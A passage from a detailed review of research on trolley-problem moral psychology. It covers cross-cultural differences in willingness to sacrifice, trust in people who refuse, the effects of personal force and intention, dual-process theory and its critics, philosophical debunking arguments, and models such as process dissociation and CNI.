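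Awad and colleagues tried to explain the variation with relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Where it is low, people keep the same friends for life and have few chances to replace them. Across the 23 countries with data on relational mobility, people were more willing to sacrifice where it was higher, with correlations of 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. The association held after controlling for individualism, religiosity and gross domestic product.

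Awad and colleagues propose social signalling as the explanation. If people distrust anyone who endorses killing one to save five, then endorsing it is risky for those who can't easily find new friends. They would avoid expressing the opinion and might even come to find it unthinkable. The explanation probably needs that last step, because participants gave their answers to a website rather than to people they knew. Awad and colleagues admit that one could also have predicted the opposite. Where people choose their partners freely, they have to compete to be chosen, which could make an untrustworthy-sounding opinion more damaging.

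Most of the correlation comes from Asian countries. Within Asia, the correlations are 0.83 to 0.95, but the reported significance levels imply a sample of only six countries, which can differ in many ways besides relational mobility. The other countries cluster together, high on both measures. Relational mobility also doesn't seem to predict moral strictness in general. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* found that it was unrelated to how far people justified false benefit claims, fare dodging, tax cheating or taking bribes.

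The correlation is also about as strong in Switch as in Footbridge. A constraint against using people as a means would reduce sacrifices in Loop and Footbridge but not in Switch, so low relational mobility seems to go with a broader reluctance to sacrifice someone. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* describes a version of the reputation account that fits this better. In this version, acting exposes a person to more praise and more blame than doing nothing, and people who can't replace their friends care most about avoiding the blame.

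Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, examined perceived disapproval more directly. They asked 94 English and 94 Chinese participants how likely they were to act in Switch and Footbridge, and how many people out of 100 would find acting morally acceptable. Both groups were more willing to act in Switch than in Footbridge, and both rated the acceptability of acting to others higher than their own likelihood of doing it. The groups gave similar estimates of acceptability, but the Chinese participants said they were less likely to act. Jiang and Harvey suggest that the Chinese participants cared more about the people who would disapprove.

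This would support the signalling account, but Jiang and Harvey call the idea speculative, and they didn't measure how much anyone cared about disapproval. The overall difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the interactions they based their interpretation on were small. They found that replacing the deaths with severe injuries that had no life-changing consequences made no detectable difference in either group. This is hard to reconcile with models that treat these choices as a weighing of harms. If injuries matter less than deaths, there is less at stake on both sides, and the softmax rule predicts answers closer to 50%.

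### Whether people trust those who refuse

Social signalling works only if endorsing the sacrifice makes a bad impression. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) tested this in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* by showing Americans two strangers' answers to Footbridge. One approved of the push because it is better to save five lives than one, and the other rejected it because killing people is just wrong. Participants rated the stranger who rejected it as more moral and more trustworthy.

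In a second study, 219 participants also played a hypothetical trust game, in which an investor gives some money to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to give back. Participants gave 63% of their money to the stranger who rejected the push and 40% to the one who approved of it, and 80% preferred to play with the one who rejected it. Participants who would have pushed the man themselves gave similar amounts to both, so Everett and colleagues concluded that people weren't simply trusting those who agreed with them.

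*Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) found that people put more trust in those who shared their view of a sacrifice. In its main case, which resembles the drifting fumes in Thomson's 1985 paper, a doctor in a military hospital can vent gas from a room with several patients into a room with one soldier. Among the 930 North Americans analysed, those who would vent the gas trusted partners who agreed with them about 1.2 points more, on a five-point scale, than partners who didn't. Those who wouldn't vent it trusted fellow refusers about 0.8 points more. Because most participants favoured venting the gas, on average they put more trust in partners who accepted the sacrifice. A pilot study with Footbridge found the same preference for agreement, but most people reject the push in that case, so participants trusted refusers more.

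If trust mainly follows agreement, endorsing the sacrifice in Switch should do little damage to a person's reputation, because about four out of five people endorse it. But relational mobility predicts answers to Switch at least as well as answers to Footbridge. Signalling could still explain the refusals in Footbridge, or in countries where opinion about Switch is more divided. When Awad and colleagues proposed their explanation, nobody had shown the effect on trust outside Western societies, which is a serious gap because the explanation relies so heavily on Asian countries.

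People who refuse the sacrifice may not deserve the extra trust they receive. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* reports a trust game between people who had answered a version of Footbridge in which a trapdoor replaces the push. According to the *Correction* (2019) by Capraro, Sippel and colleagues, players sent 69.2% of their money to partners who had refused the sacrifice and 57.7% to partners who had accepted it. The refusers were no more trustworthy than the others. Accepting the sacrifice can also make a good impression. In *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, participants associated acceptance with competence and refusal with warmth.

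### Who answered, and what other samples show

About 20,000 of the website's participants filled in an optional survey about themselves. 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32, 73% had a college education, and 36% were young, college-educated men. The respondents were also fairly left-wing and not very religious. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is unrepresentative, but point out that, to their knowledge, nobody had put these dilemmas to nationally representative samples in 42 countries. Still, the 51% for Footbridge is a poor estimate of what people in general think.

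That figure is probably too high. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 psychology experiments in dozens of samples around the world, including two on the trolley problem. In the first, 71% thought it permissible for someone on a runaway train to turn it from five people towards one, but 17% thought it permissible to push a man in front of the train. The difference was significant in every sample. An earlier web survey had found a larger difference, 89% against 11%.

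The wording of the question makes the contrast with the website more puzzling. Three times as many people on the website said that someone *should* push the man, which is a stronger claim than saying that he may. Self-selection is one likely reason. Another is that visitors answered all three cases in one session, so some who had just sacrificed a man in Switch may have wanted to be consistent. Familiarity may also have contributed, since Klein and colleagues found a somewhat smaller difference among people who already knew the problem.

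Their second experiment used two versions of Loop. In one, the man's body stops the train. In the other, a heavy object behind him would stop it anyway, so his death is a side effect. The act was judged permissible by 53% of participants when the man's body was needed and 64% when it was not, a difference of about 0.46 in log-odds. This is close to the website's gap between Switch and Loop, although the cases differ. Only 18% of the individual samples showed a significant difference, all in this direction. Differences of this size are easy to miss without thousands of participants.

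The table compares Switch and Footbridge across studies, including an earlier survey of Americans and Chinese that Jiang and Harvey cite.

| Study | Accept in Switch | Accept in Footbridge | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, average of 42 countries | 81% | 51% | 1.4 |
| Klein and colleagues, all samples | 71% | 17% | 2.4 |
| Earlier survey, Americans | 81% | 39% | 1.9 |
| Earlier survey, Chinese | 52% | 22% | 1.3 |

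Resistance to pushing is greater in every comparison, but the size of the difference ranges from 1.3 to 2.4. A model that treated the website's 1.4 as a constant of human psychology would badly overpredict how many of Klein and colleagues' participants approve of the push.

Age may explain some of this. Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018), in *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?*, found that older people approve of sacrifices less often than younger people do. People might become less accepting as they age, or later generations might be more accepting from the start. The researchers asked a panel to judge the same dilemmas again after eight years and found no overall change. They also compared people of the same age at different times, and the more recent group accepted sacrifices more. Both results favour a difference between generations, though the more recent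 group might have differed in other ways, such as having heard more about trolley problems. Awad and colleagues cite acceptance rates of roughly 45 to 60% in Footbridge-type cases for people born after 1990, about the same as in their own young sample.

The reason the generations differ is less clear. Hannikainen and colleagues offer two interpretations. The gloomy one links accepting the sacrifice to psychopathic traits and to trouble telling one's own emotions apart. In the hopeful one, rising cognitive ability makes people more willing to question their intuitions. Their three studies don't show which is right.

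### Explaining the shared order

Awad and colleagues argue that basic cognitive processes explain the order better than cultural norms do, because it is the same in every country. The data do rule out an order peculiar to the West or to one language. The skewed sample matters less here than it did for the percentages, because an earlier survey with random samples also found more support for Switch than for Loop in the United States, China and Russia.

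Jiang and Harvey object that no evidence supports the inference from a universal order to basic cognitive processes. Norms can be universal too. Every culture forbids some kinds of homicide, and most may have found it useful to forbid direct attacks more strictly than acts with dangerous side effects, much as Hare's account would predict. Even if the cause is cognitive, we can't identify it from the order alone. Footbridge differs from Switch both in using the man as a means and in requiring physical force, so experiments must vary these two factors independently to separate their effects.

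All 42 samples also consisted of people who had internet access and could read one of ten major languages. For *Small-scale utilitarianism*, Winking and Koster (2021) studied a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito farmers in Nicaragua. Of the villagers asked, 93.5% said they would throw the switch and 78.1% said they would push the man. With about 32 people per case, this difference was not significant, although in log-odds it was as large as the difference on the website. In a version with stampeding cattle, 93.9% said they would close a gate to send the herd towards one man and 62.1% said they would push a man off a fence into the herd's path, a significant difference.

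When 120 villagers later *rated* the acts from very bad to very good, the difference between Switch and Footbridge almost vanished, with averages of 3.70 and 3.64 out of 5. The order may therefore depend on the question asked, at least in this village. Many villagers explained their ratings by the number of deaths, and one said that burying five people is a lot of work.

Winking and Koster also describe a study of the Yali in Papua, Indonesia, who rarely chose to sacrifice the one. The researchers thought the Yali mostly feared revenge by the victim's relatives. If so, the Yali refused because of the consequences, which is a reason a utilitarian could accept.

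## What makes people refuse to push in the Footbridge experiments

The agent in Footbridge touches the victim, uses his own strength, stands next to him and needs his body to stop the trolley. None of this is true in Switch. Psychologists have written cases between the two that change one feature at a time, to find out which features people object to.

### Action, intention and contact

*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) used 18 pairs of stories. The stories in each pair were as alike as possible except for one feature. Six pairs compared harmful acts with harmful omissions, six compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect, and six compared harm with and without physical contact. On a website, 332 people rated what the character did from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

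Four of the stories involve a runaway boxcar and a man on a footbridge:

- Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track. The lever also happens to drop the man onto that track, where the boxcar hits him.
- Evan pulls a lever that drops the man in front of the boxcar, so that his body will stop it.
- Frank pushes the man in front of the boxcar for the same purpose.
- Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling in front of the boxcar, but lets him fall so that his body will stop it.

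Comparing these stories two at a time isolates each feature. The last column gives Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation.

| Feature added | Stories compared | Drop in rating | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting instead of allowing | Jeff and Evan | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Harm as a means | Dennis and Evan | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Physical contact | Evan and Frank | 1.07 | 0.62 |

The rating is 1.57 points lower for Frank, who does what the agent does in Footbridge, than for Dennis, whose story resembles Switch. Using the man as a means accounts for about a third of this difference, and touching him for about two-thirds. Contact had less effect in the other stories. Across the six pairs of stories for each feature, the median effect size (d) was about 0.45 for action and a little over 0.2 for both intention and contact. All 18 differences were statistically significant except one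 for a contact pair.

Cushman and colleagues then showed participants pairs of scenarios they had rated differently and asked them to explain why. People gave a reason that could account for their ratings in 81% of explanations for the action pairs, 60% for the contact pairs and only 32% for the intention pairs. Many said they couldn't explain the difference between means and side effects, or denied that there was one. Some of those who noticed the role of contact rejected it as a reason. One participant felt "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing".

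People can follow something like the doctrine of double effect without being able to state it. Someone who correctly cites the difference between acting and allowing may have reasoned from it, or may have worked it out only when asked to explain their judgment.

### Personal force

When Frank pushes the man, he both touches him and uses his own strength. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) separates the two by defining personal force as force that comes from the agent's muscles and acts directly on the victim. Pushing someone with a pole involves personal force without contact. Opening a trapdoor under him involves neither contact nor personal force, because gravity moves him.

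The researchers approached people in public places in New York and Boston and asked each of them to read one version of Footbridge and rate the moral acceptability of the agent's action on a nine-point scale. In the four versions, the agent pushes the man by hand, pushes him with a pole, drops him through a trapdoor using a switch next to him, or drops him through a trapdoor using a switch some distance away. Between 72 and 160 people read each version.

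Neither using a pole instead of hands nor standing further from the trapdoor significantly changed how acceptable people found the act. But they rated pushing with the pole less acceptable than opening the trapdoor from nearby (d = 0.40). The same pattern appeared among 91 people who read about an overloaded speedboat that can save five swimmers only if one passenger goes overboard. On a seven-point scale, pushing him out by hand scored 2.28 and pushing him with an oar 2.33, while accelerating so that he fell off the back scored 3.3. The earlier effect of contact was probably due to the physical force used in pushing.

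Greene and colleagues also checked whether people doubted the story. Participants who thought the plan would turn out worse in real life rated it less acceptable, but the effect of force remained after adjusting for this.

A second experiment tested whether force matters when the harm is only a side effect. It used four cases. Two were Loop and a version of Loop in which a heavy weight behind the man would stop the trolley anyway. The other two were new cases in which Joe must cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will divert the trolley, and a man is in his way. In one, Joe runs into the man and knocks him off by accident, though he foresees it. In the other, he pushes the man off to get past. Among 366 people, only pushing the man off to get past scored significantly lower than the other acts.

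To see whether the result held more widely, Greene and colleagues re-examined the 19 stories from 2006 in which someone acts. The average ratings on the seven-point scale were:

| | Harm as a side effect | Harm as a means |
|---|---|---|
| No personal force | 4.25 | 3.58 |
| Personal force | 4.53 | 2.92 |

Let M be 1 if the harm is a means and 0 if it isn't, and let F be 1 if the agent uses personal force and 0 if he doesn't. The four averages are then

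rating = 4.25 − 0.67M + 0.28F − 0.94MF

The last term is an interaction, which applies only when an act both uses someone as a means and involves force. Force alone made no significant difference, but force used on someone as a means lowered the rating sharply. A model with separate fixed penalties for using people and using force would not capture this effect. The numbers are rough because only three stories combined means and force.

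The two experiments gave different results for harm as a means *without* force. In the re-examined stories, it significantly lowered the rating, by 0.67. But the second experiment found no difference between Loop and the version with the weight, whereas Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) had found one in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*. Greene and colleagues blame the wording of the 2007 study, which called the man a "heavy object" only in the version where his body stops the trolley. Klein and colleagues' later result with two versions of Loop is open to the same objection if they kept that wording.

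The man whom Joe pushes aside also may not be a means. Like Foot's cavers, Joe only needs someone out of the way, and the fall does nothing to help the five. Greene and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that this push scored about 5 out of 9, roughly the same as the trapdoor in their first experiment. Using a man's body without force therefore seemed about as bad as using force on a man whose body isn't needed, although different people rated the two cases.

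### The same cases in 45 countries

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated these experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, whom they grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. They excluded 81% of the participants from their main analysis, mostly for already knowing this kind of dilemma or failing an attention check.

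People in every cluster rated using the pole lower than opening the trapdoor, and opening the trapdoor lower than throwing the switch in Switch. Bago and colleagues treat the second difference as the effect of intention. The table gives each drop in points on the nine-point scale, with d in brackets.

| Cluster | From Switch to the trapdoor | From the trapdoor to the pole |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.99 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.38) |
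| Southern | 1.47 (0.64) | 1.10 (0.51) |
| Western | 1.46 (0.70) | 0.59 (0.29) |

The two columns add up to the difference between Switch and pushing the man with a pole. Personal force accounts for 46% of that difference in the Eastern cluster, 43% in the Southern and 29% in the Western. The rest, more than half in each cluster, comes from the step from Switch to the trapdoor, where the agent doesn't use his own muscles to push the man. But that step changes more than intention. The agent uses the man as a means, and he also drops him into danger instead of redirecting an existing danger, which on Thomson's 1985 account is a separate reason to object.

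The interaction between force and intention was harder to reproduce. Bago and colleagues required a Bayes factor of at least 10, meaning that the data had to be at least ten times as likely if the interaction existed as if it did not. The Western data easily exceeded this threshold, the Southern data fell just short of it at 9.4, and the Eastern data were uninformative at 0.6. In the West, the interaction explained about 2% of the variation that remained after accounting for the separate effects of force and intention, the same share as in the American experiment.

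The uncertain results don't show that the interaction occurs only in the West. The researchers had planned for 1,800 participants per cluster, but after exclusions they had 323 in the East and 690 in the South. When they excluded nobody, the evidence for the interaction became strong in all three clusters for the trolley cases, but for the speedboat cases it was strong only in the West. They found no strong link between collectivism and the size of any of these effects.

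### Emotional alarms and unconscious rules

The best-known explanation of how these features produce a refusal is the dual-process theory of Joshua Greene, an American psychologist and philosopher. On this theory, the thought of pushing a man to his death triggers a fast, automatic emotional response against it, while a slower, more effortful process counts the lives. In Switch the emotional response is weak or absent, so people usually decide by the number of lives. In Footbridge the two processes conflict, and most people follow the emotional response. Those who approve of the push have to override it.

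Based on the 2009 experiments, Greene and colleagues propose that the alarm may come from a part of the mind that checks plans of action and rejects any plan that reaches its goal by harming someone with the agent's own muscles. The check would miss a harm that isn't a step in the plan, however violent. This would explain why knocking the man off the bridge by accident had little effect on people's judgments.

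Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, distinguish two ideas that are easy to run together, that moral judgements are automatic and that emotions drive them. The American legal scholar John Mikhail accepts the first without the second. He compares moral judgement to grammar. Speakers can hear that a sentence is wrong without knowing the rule it breaks, and on his view people can likewise recognise a forbidden killing by rules that they can't state. The mind applies these rules in several steps:

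1. It puts the events in order and works out what causes what.
2. It identifies the good and bad effects, here five people surviving and one dying.
3. It works out the agent's plan. Whatever leads to the goal is a means, and any other foreseen effect is a side effect.
4. It classifies the acts in terms that a lawyer would recognise, such as battery (touching or striking someone without consent) and homicide.
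5. It forbids battery or homicide as a means, but may permit the same harm as a side effect if the good effects are greater and no better option exists.

These rules forbid the push and permit throwing the switch. The verdict doesn't require an emotion, though one may follow. Mikhail's theory fits the finding that people judge harm used as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, and mostly can't explain why. It explains the pole and trapdoor cases less well, since both involve an intentional attack on the man without his consent. One could add a rule about muscular force, but lawyers don't treat murder as a lesser offence when the killer uses a trapdoor.

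The rules may not be specifically moral either. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between acts and omissions and between means and side effects also change how people represent events in non-moral terms. They argue that the distinctions influence moral judgement through these more general representations. If so, Mikhail's first three steps could be right even if there is no separate moral grammar.

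The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon proposed in 2006 that refusing to push requires both a rule and a feeling. They tested this with stories in which a mother forbids her children to break any of the teacups. Billy sees that his toy train is about to run through five cups and diverts it onto a track where it breaks one. Susie sees that a toy truck is about to crush five cups and throws another cup at it to stop it. People were more likely to say that Susie had broken the rule than that Billy had, but they generally thought that both had done the right thing, all things considered.

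Breaking a teacup presumably doesn't upset people much, so they can notice that someone has broken a rule without feeling much about it, and can forgive the breach. On Nichols and Mallon's account, the push in Footbridge also breaks a rule, but it is so upsetting that people judge it wrong overall. The account explains why some violations seem worse than others, but not why Susie breaks the rule and Billy doesn't. For that, Nichols and Mallon would need something like Mikhail's distinction between means and side effects.

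Moral rules also seem to influence people's judgments more in some settings than in others. Bartels (2008) found that these rules affected how people rated a decision to harm when they judged it on its own. When they evaluated both options together, the total harm affected their ratings, but the distinction between doing and allowing harm did not. This suggests that the rules are not purely automatic, because an automatic rule should be harder to set aside.

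### Brain scans, cognitive load and response times

The dual-process theory began with a brain-imaging study by Greene and his collaborators, published in *Science* in 2001. In each of two experiments, nine people judged 60 dilemmas while lying in a scanner. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if the action would seriously harm a particular person and the harm didn't come from diverting an existing threat, which made Footbridge personal and Switch impersonal. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that the researchers associated with emotion, and impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with working memory. People were also slow to call a personal violation appropriate, as one would expect if they first had to overcome an emotional response.

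Greene (2004), in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, compared brain activity when people gave different answers to difficult personal dilemmas. Several frontal and parietal areas were more active when people accepted the sacrifice, which Greene interpreted as a sign of cognitive control.

In 2008 Greene and his collaborators tried to interfere with the slow process. People read dilemmas while digits scrolled across the screen, and in one condition they had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. The extra task slowed people down when they accepted the sacrifice but not when they refused it. The researchers also looked for a change in how many people accepted the sacrifice, but found none.

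The 2001 response-time results depended on a few unusual dilemmas. McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and Mackenzie reanalysed the data in 2009 and found several personal dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of people had approved of the act. Quick rejections in these cases had lowered the average time for saying no. When these dilemmas were excluded, people took longer over personal dilemmas whichever answer they gave. Greene replied in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction* (2009) that the theory doesn't depend on sorting dilemmas into personal and impersonal, and that the critics had ignored newer evidence, including the load experiment.

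Response times are difficult to compare because people tend to give unusual answers more slowly. If only a few people approve of the push, their answers may be slow for that reason alone. To account for this, Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay analyzed 26 datasets in 2017, estimating how readily each person accepted sacrifices and how strongly each dilemma discouraged accepting one. They then looked at the point where the two balanced, so that either answer was equally likely. Under the softmax rule, the value difference is zero at this point. If accepting a sacrifice required people to correct a first impulse, it should still have taken longer than refusing, but the two took the same time.

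In 2019, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people to answer a dilemma as fast as they could and then again after thinking it over. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) reports that about 74% of the pairs of answers accepted the sacrifice both times, and only about 11% changed from refusing to accepting. So in about 87% of the cases where people accepted the sacrifice in the end, they had also accepted it at first.

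Other tests of the theory's claim that accepting a sacrifice takes effort have also given it little support. Tinghög and colleagues (2016) tested more than 1,400 people and found that neither time pressure nor mental load changed how often they accepted sacrifices. Across 68 experiments with about 14,000 participants, the average effect was 0.06 standard deviations in the predicted direction, which is not statistically significant. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) found no association between intelligence and accepting sacrifices in three studies with 675 people (r = −0.02). Greene's theory doesn't strictly require such an association, but it would have been a natural result if better reasoners were better at overriding their emotional response.

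Quinlan and Cohen argue that the whole research programme depends on labelling answers "utilitarian" or "deontological". The label reveals how someone reasoned only under very strong assumptions: people use only those two kinds of reasoning, each kind always recommends the same answer, and nobody makes a mistake. In the softmax example with d = 2, a single process that only counts lives, with some noise, would still produce 12% refusals, and a researcher who used the labels would count them all as deontological. The dilemmas don't always fit the labels either, since five professional philosophers who examined one widely used set found that fewer than half of its dilemmas offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

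Bago and colleagues' data give another reason to be cautious about labeling choices utilitarian or deontological. Acceptance of sacrifices correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with a questionnaire measure of willingness to harm people for a greater good, but only at 0.05 to 0.20 with concern for everyone's welfare, which is at least as central to utilitarianism.

Quinlan and Cohen are also right that the scans are weak evidence. The 2001 study compared brain activity between dilemmas, not between answers, and researchers can't infer a specific process from activity in a brain area that takes part in many. In 2004, an area associated with emotion was more active when people *accepted* sacrifices. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area important for emotion, accept more sacrifices in cases like Footbridge, which seems to support the theory. But the main study had only six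 such patients, and researchers disagreed about whether the damage had spared the areas used for reasoning, as the theory required.

The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable goes too far, because Quinlan and Cohen themselves list predictions that failed. What the later evidence mainly undermines is the time course, a fast refusal that slow reasoning sometimes corrects. An emotional reaction to the push could still lower its value from the start, alongside the number of lives and any rule against killing. Such an account would fit the experiments on personal force, but the feeling would then be one influence on the decision among several, and accepting the sacrifice would need no special effort. (A general reluctance to act might lower acceptance too, but it can't explain why the pole seems worse than the trapdoor, since both require action.)

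### Which case people see first

Answers also depend on the order of the cases. People who have just considered Footbridge are less willing to approve of throwing the switch than people who see Switch first, but seeing Switch first does little to make the push more acceptable. People seem to feel some pressure to reject a second killing that saves five after rejecting the first, but they apparently don't feel bound to accept the push after approving of the switch. A wish to be consistent is therefore a less likely explanation for the high acceptance of the push on the Moral Machine website.

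Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers, who know the cases well, about as much as other academics and people outside universities. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect. In a 2015 follow-up, the researchers made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case, but the delay didn't reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion before the study.

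People's judgments about Loop are especially sensitive to the order in which they read the cases. Matthew Liao and colleagues found in 2012 that people were more willing to turn the trolley in Loop if they had just read Switch than if they had just read a case like Footbridge. Thomson's readers reach Loop after accepting that the trolley may be turned in Switch, so they may agree with her partly because of the order of her examples. She may still be right about Loop, but philosophers who test a principle against their judgment of it should probably give that judgment less weight than their judgments of Switch and Footbridge, which differ from each other whichever case comes first.

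### Whether one can explain the refusal away

Greene and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer think that the psychology of Footbridge counts against deontology. Singer made the argument in "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), and Greene developed it in "The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul" (2008). Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People refuse to push because the act sets off an alarm about violence at close quarters.
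2. Humans evolved this alarm in small groups, where hands and simple weapons were the only ways to kill. Nobody could kill by throwing a railway switch, so nobody evolved an alarm about it.
3. Whether someone kills with his muscles or with a switch makes no moral difference.
4. The refusal to push therefore has no moral weight, and we should go by the number of lives.

The American philosopher Selim Berker replied in "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009). His main objection is that the argument depends on its third step, which is a moral claim. A scan can show that people respond to close-up violence, and an experiment can show that they respond to muscular force, but neither can show that they are wrong to respond this way. Greene and Singer have to reach that conclusion by thinking about cases, as philosophers always have. Berker concludes that the neuroscience gives the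 argument no real support.

The second step can't replace the moral premise. If having evolved discredits a judgement, it also discredits the concern for other people's lives that makes us want to save the five, since that concern presumably evolved too. Singer answers that the preference for more lives over fewer comes from reason and isn't merely a product of evolution. But a deontologist can say the same about the principle that one may not use people.

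In "Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality" (2014), Greene accepted that the argument needs a moral premise but argued that the science is still useful. He compares it to discovering that juries treat defendants differently because of their race. This shows a problem with the verdicts only if we assume that race is irrelevant to guilt. Everyone accepts that assumption, but without the research people might not have known that race was affecting the juries. Cushman and colleagues' findings support Greene, since they show that people often don't know what they are responding to and that some reject the influence of physical contact once they notice it. Berker is right that experiments can't supply the moral premise, but they can supply a fact that people need to apply it.

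The bigger difficulty is with the first step, because muscular force explains only part of the resistance. In Bago and colleagues' data, it accounts for less than half of the difference between Switch and the pole case in every cluster. The rest is the difference between Switch and the trapdoor case, where the agent uses the man's body to stop the trolley and drops him into danger that he wasn't in. Thomson, Quinn and Kamm all consider at least one of these facts morally important. The premise that muscular force is morally irrelevant is plausible, and few deontologists would defend a rule that forbids poles and permits trapdoors. But to dismiss the rest of the resistance, Greene and Singer would have to argue that it makes no difference whether one uses a person as a means, which deontologists deny.

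Greene and colleagues try to answer this by pointing to the interaction between intention and personal force. If people object to harm as a means mainly when someone inflicts it with his muscles, then the intuitions that support double effect may depend on a feature that nobody thinks important. This should worry anyone who accepts the doctrine only because it matches common judgements. Without force, the effect of intention disappeared in the comparison between the two versions of Loop but not in the re-examined stories from 2006, so the worry is smaller than it would otherwise be.

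Even a successful argument against the refusal to push would leave open whether one should push. If the difference between a push and a switch is morally irrelevant, one should treat the two cases alike, but one could do so by rejecting both sacrifices, as Thomson did in 2008. To accept both, as Singer does, one needs a separate reason to trust the judgement that five lives outweigh one when saving the five requires killing the one.

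## Telling a moral rule from a reluctance to act with the CNI model

Someone who refuses to push the man in Footbridge may think it wrong to kill him, or may just prefer not to intervene. The standard cases can't separate these motives, because saving the five always requires acting. Accepting the sacrifice is just as ambiguous. *CAN Algorithm* (Liu and Liao, 2021) lists three reasons why a person might throw the switch: caring a lot about the outcome, caring little about the norm against harming people, or preferring to act regardless of norms and outcomes.

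Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, describe a version of Footbridge that separates the two motives for refusing to push. The man is already about to fall in front of the trolley, and you could save him by grabbing his arm. Someone who follows a norm of protecting people from harm will grab it, while someone who prefers inaction will let him fall. A utilitarian will also let him fall, to save the five, so researchers need several kinds of case to tell all three people apart.

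### Accepting a sacrifice out of indifference

People with psychopathic traits tend to accept more sacrifices, and so do people with some other traits that don't suggest much concern for the overall good. In 2011, Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro found this for Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others) and for a sense that life is meaningless.

Guy Kahane and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who accepted sacrificing one person to save others were no more likely than other people to make the most distinctively utilitarian judgments, such as that we should give up a lot to help distant strangers. Conway and Kahane disagree about how useful the dilemmas are, but they agree that a willingness to push someone else off a bridge is weak evidence of a willingness to give up one's own income or life.

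This led to a two-dimensional account of utilitarian psychology, which Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues (2025), in *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, summarise. On this account, utilitarianism departs from common-sense morality not only in its readiness to sacrifice people but also in demanding equal concern for everyone, however distant. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures agreement with these two ideas separately:

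- Instrumental harm has four items, three about harming people to help more people and one about political oppression for the sake of citizens' well-being.
- Impartial beneficence has five items. One asks whether we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it, and another whether one must sacrifice a leg to save a stranger's life.

A utilitarian should agree with both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, but in the general population the two scores show no consistent association. In most studies, people with more empathic concern score higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. Trolley cases test only willingness to harm, so they can't distinguish a utilitarian from a callous person.

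### Process dissociation

Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, used process dissociation, a method they borrowed from memory research, to try to separate concern for outcomes from aversion to harm. It compares cases where a harmful act does more good than harm with cases where it doesn't. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, in *Moral Dilemmas*, describe two of Greene's dilemmas that differ in roughly this way. In one, villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers, and a mother must smother her crying baby or the soldiers will find and kill them all. In the other, a new mother considers killing her baby simply because she doesn't want it.

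The model assumes that outcomes determine a person's answer with probability U. The person then accepts harm that pays and rejects harm that doesn't. If outcomes don't determine the answer, aversion to harm does so with probability D, and the person rejects the harm in both kinds of case. If neither applies, the person accepts the harm in both. This gives two equations:

P(reject harm that doesn't pay) = U + (1 − U)D

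P(reject harm that pays) = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second from the first leaves U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D. Suppose that a participant rejects harm in 80% of the cases where it doesn't pay and in 50% of those where it does. Then

U = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30

D = 0.50 / 0.70 ≈ 0.71

Another participant might reject 60% of the sacrifices that aren't worthwhile and 30% of those that are. His U is also 0.30, but his D is only 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. He accepts more of the worthwhile sacrifices than the first participant does (70% rather than 50%), but he pays no more attention to whether a sacrifice is worthwhile.

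People with antisocial traits seem to resemble him. Conway, in *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, reports that Machiavellianism, psychopathy and a sense of meaninglessness were associated with a lower D, not a higher U. People who consider it important to be moral scored higher on both U and D. Ordinary scoring had hidden this because U and D push answers to a standard dilemma in opposite directions.

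Conway and Gawronski also found that giving participants a second mental task lowered U but not D, while making them feel more empathy raised D but not U. This fits the dual-process theory. But process dissociation uses only cases where acting is harmful, so someone who never acts will get a D of 1.

### Four kinds of dilemma

*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) proposed the CNI model to separate following a moral rule from a reluctance to act. The model adds dilemmas in which a norm requires someone to act. C stands for sensitivity to consequences, N for sensitivity to norms and I for a general preference for inaction. Each is a probability, and an I of 0.5 means no general preference between acting and not acting.

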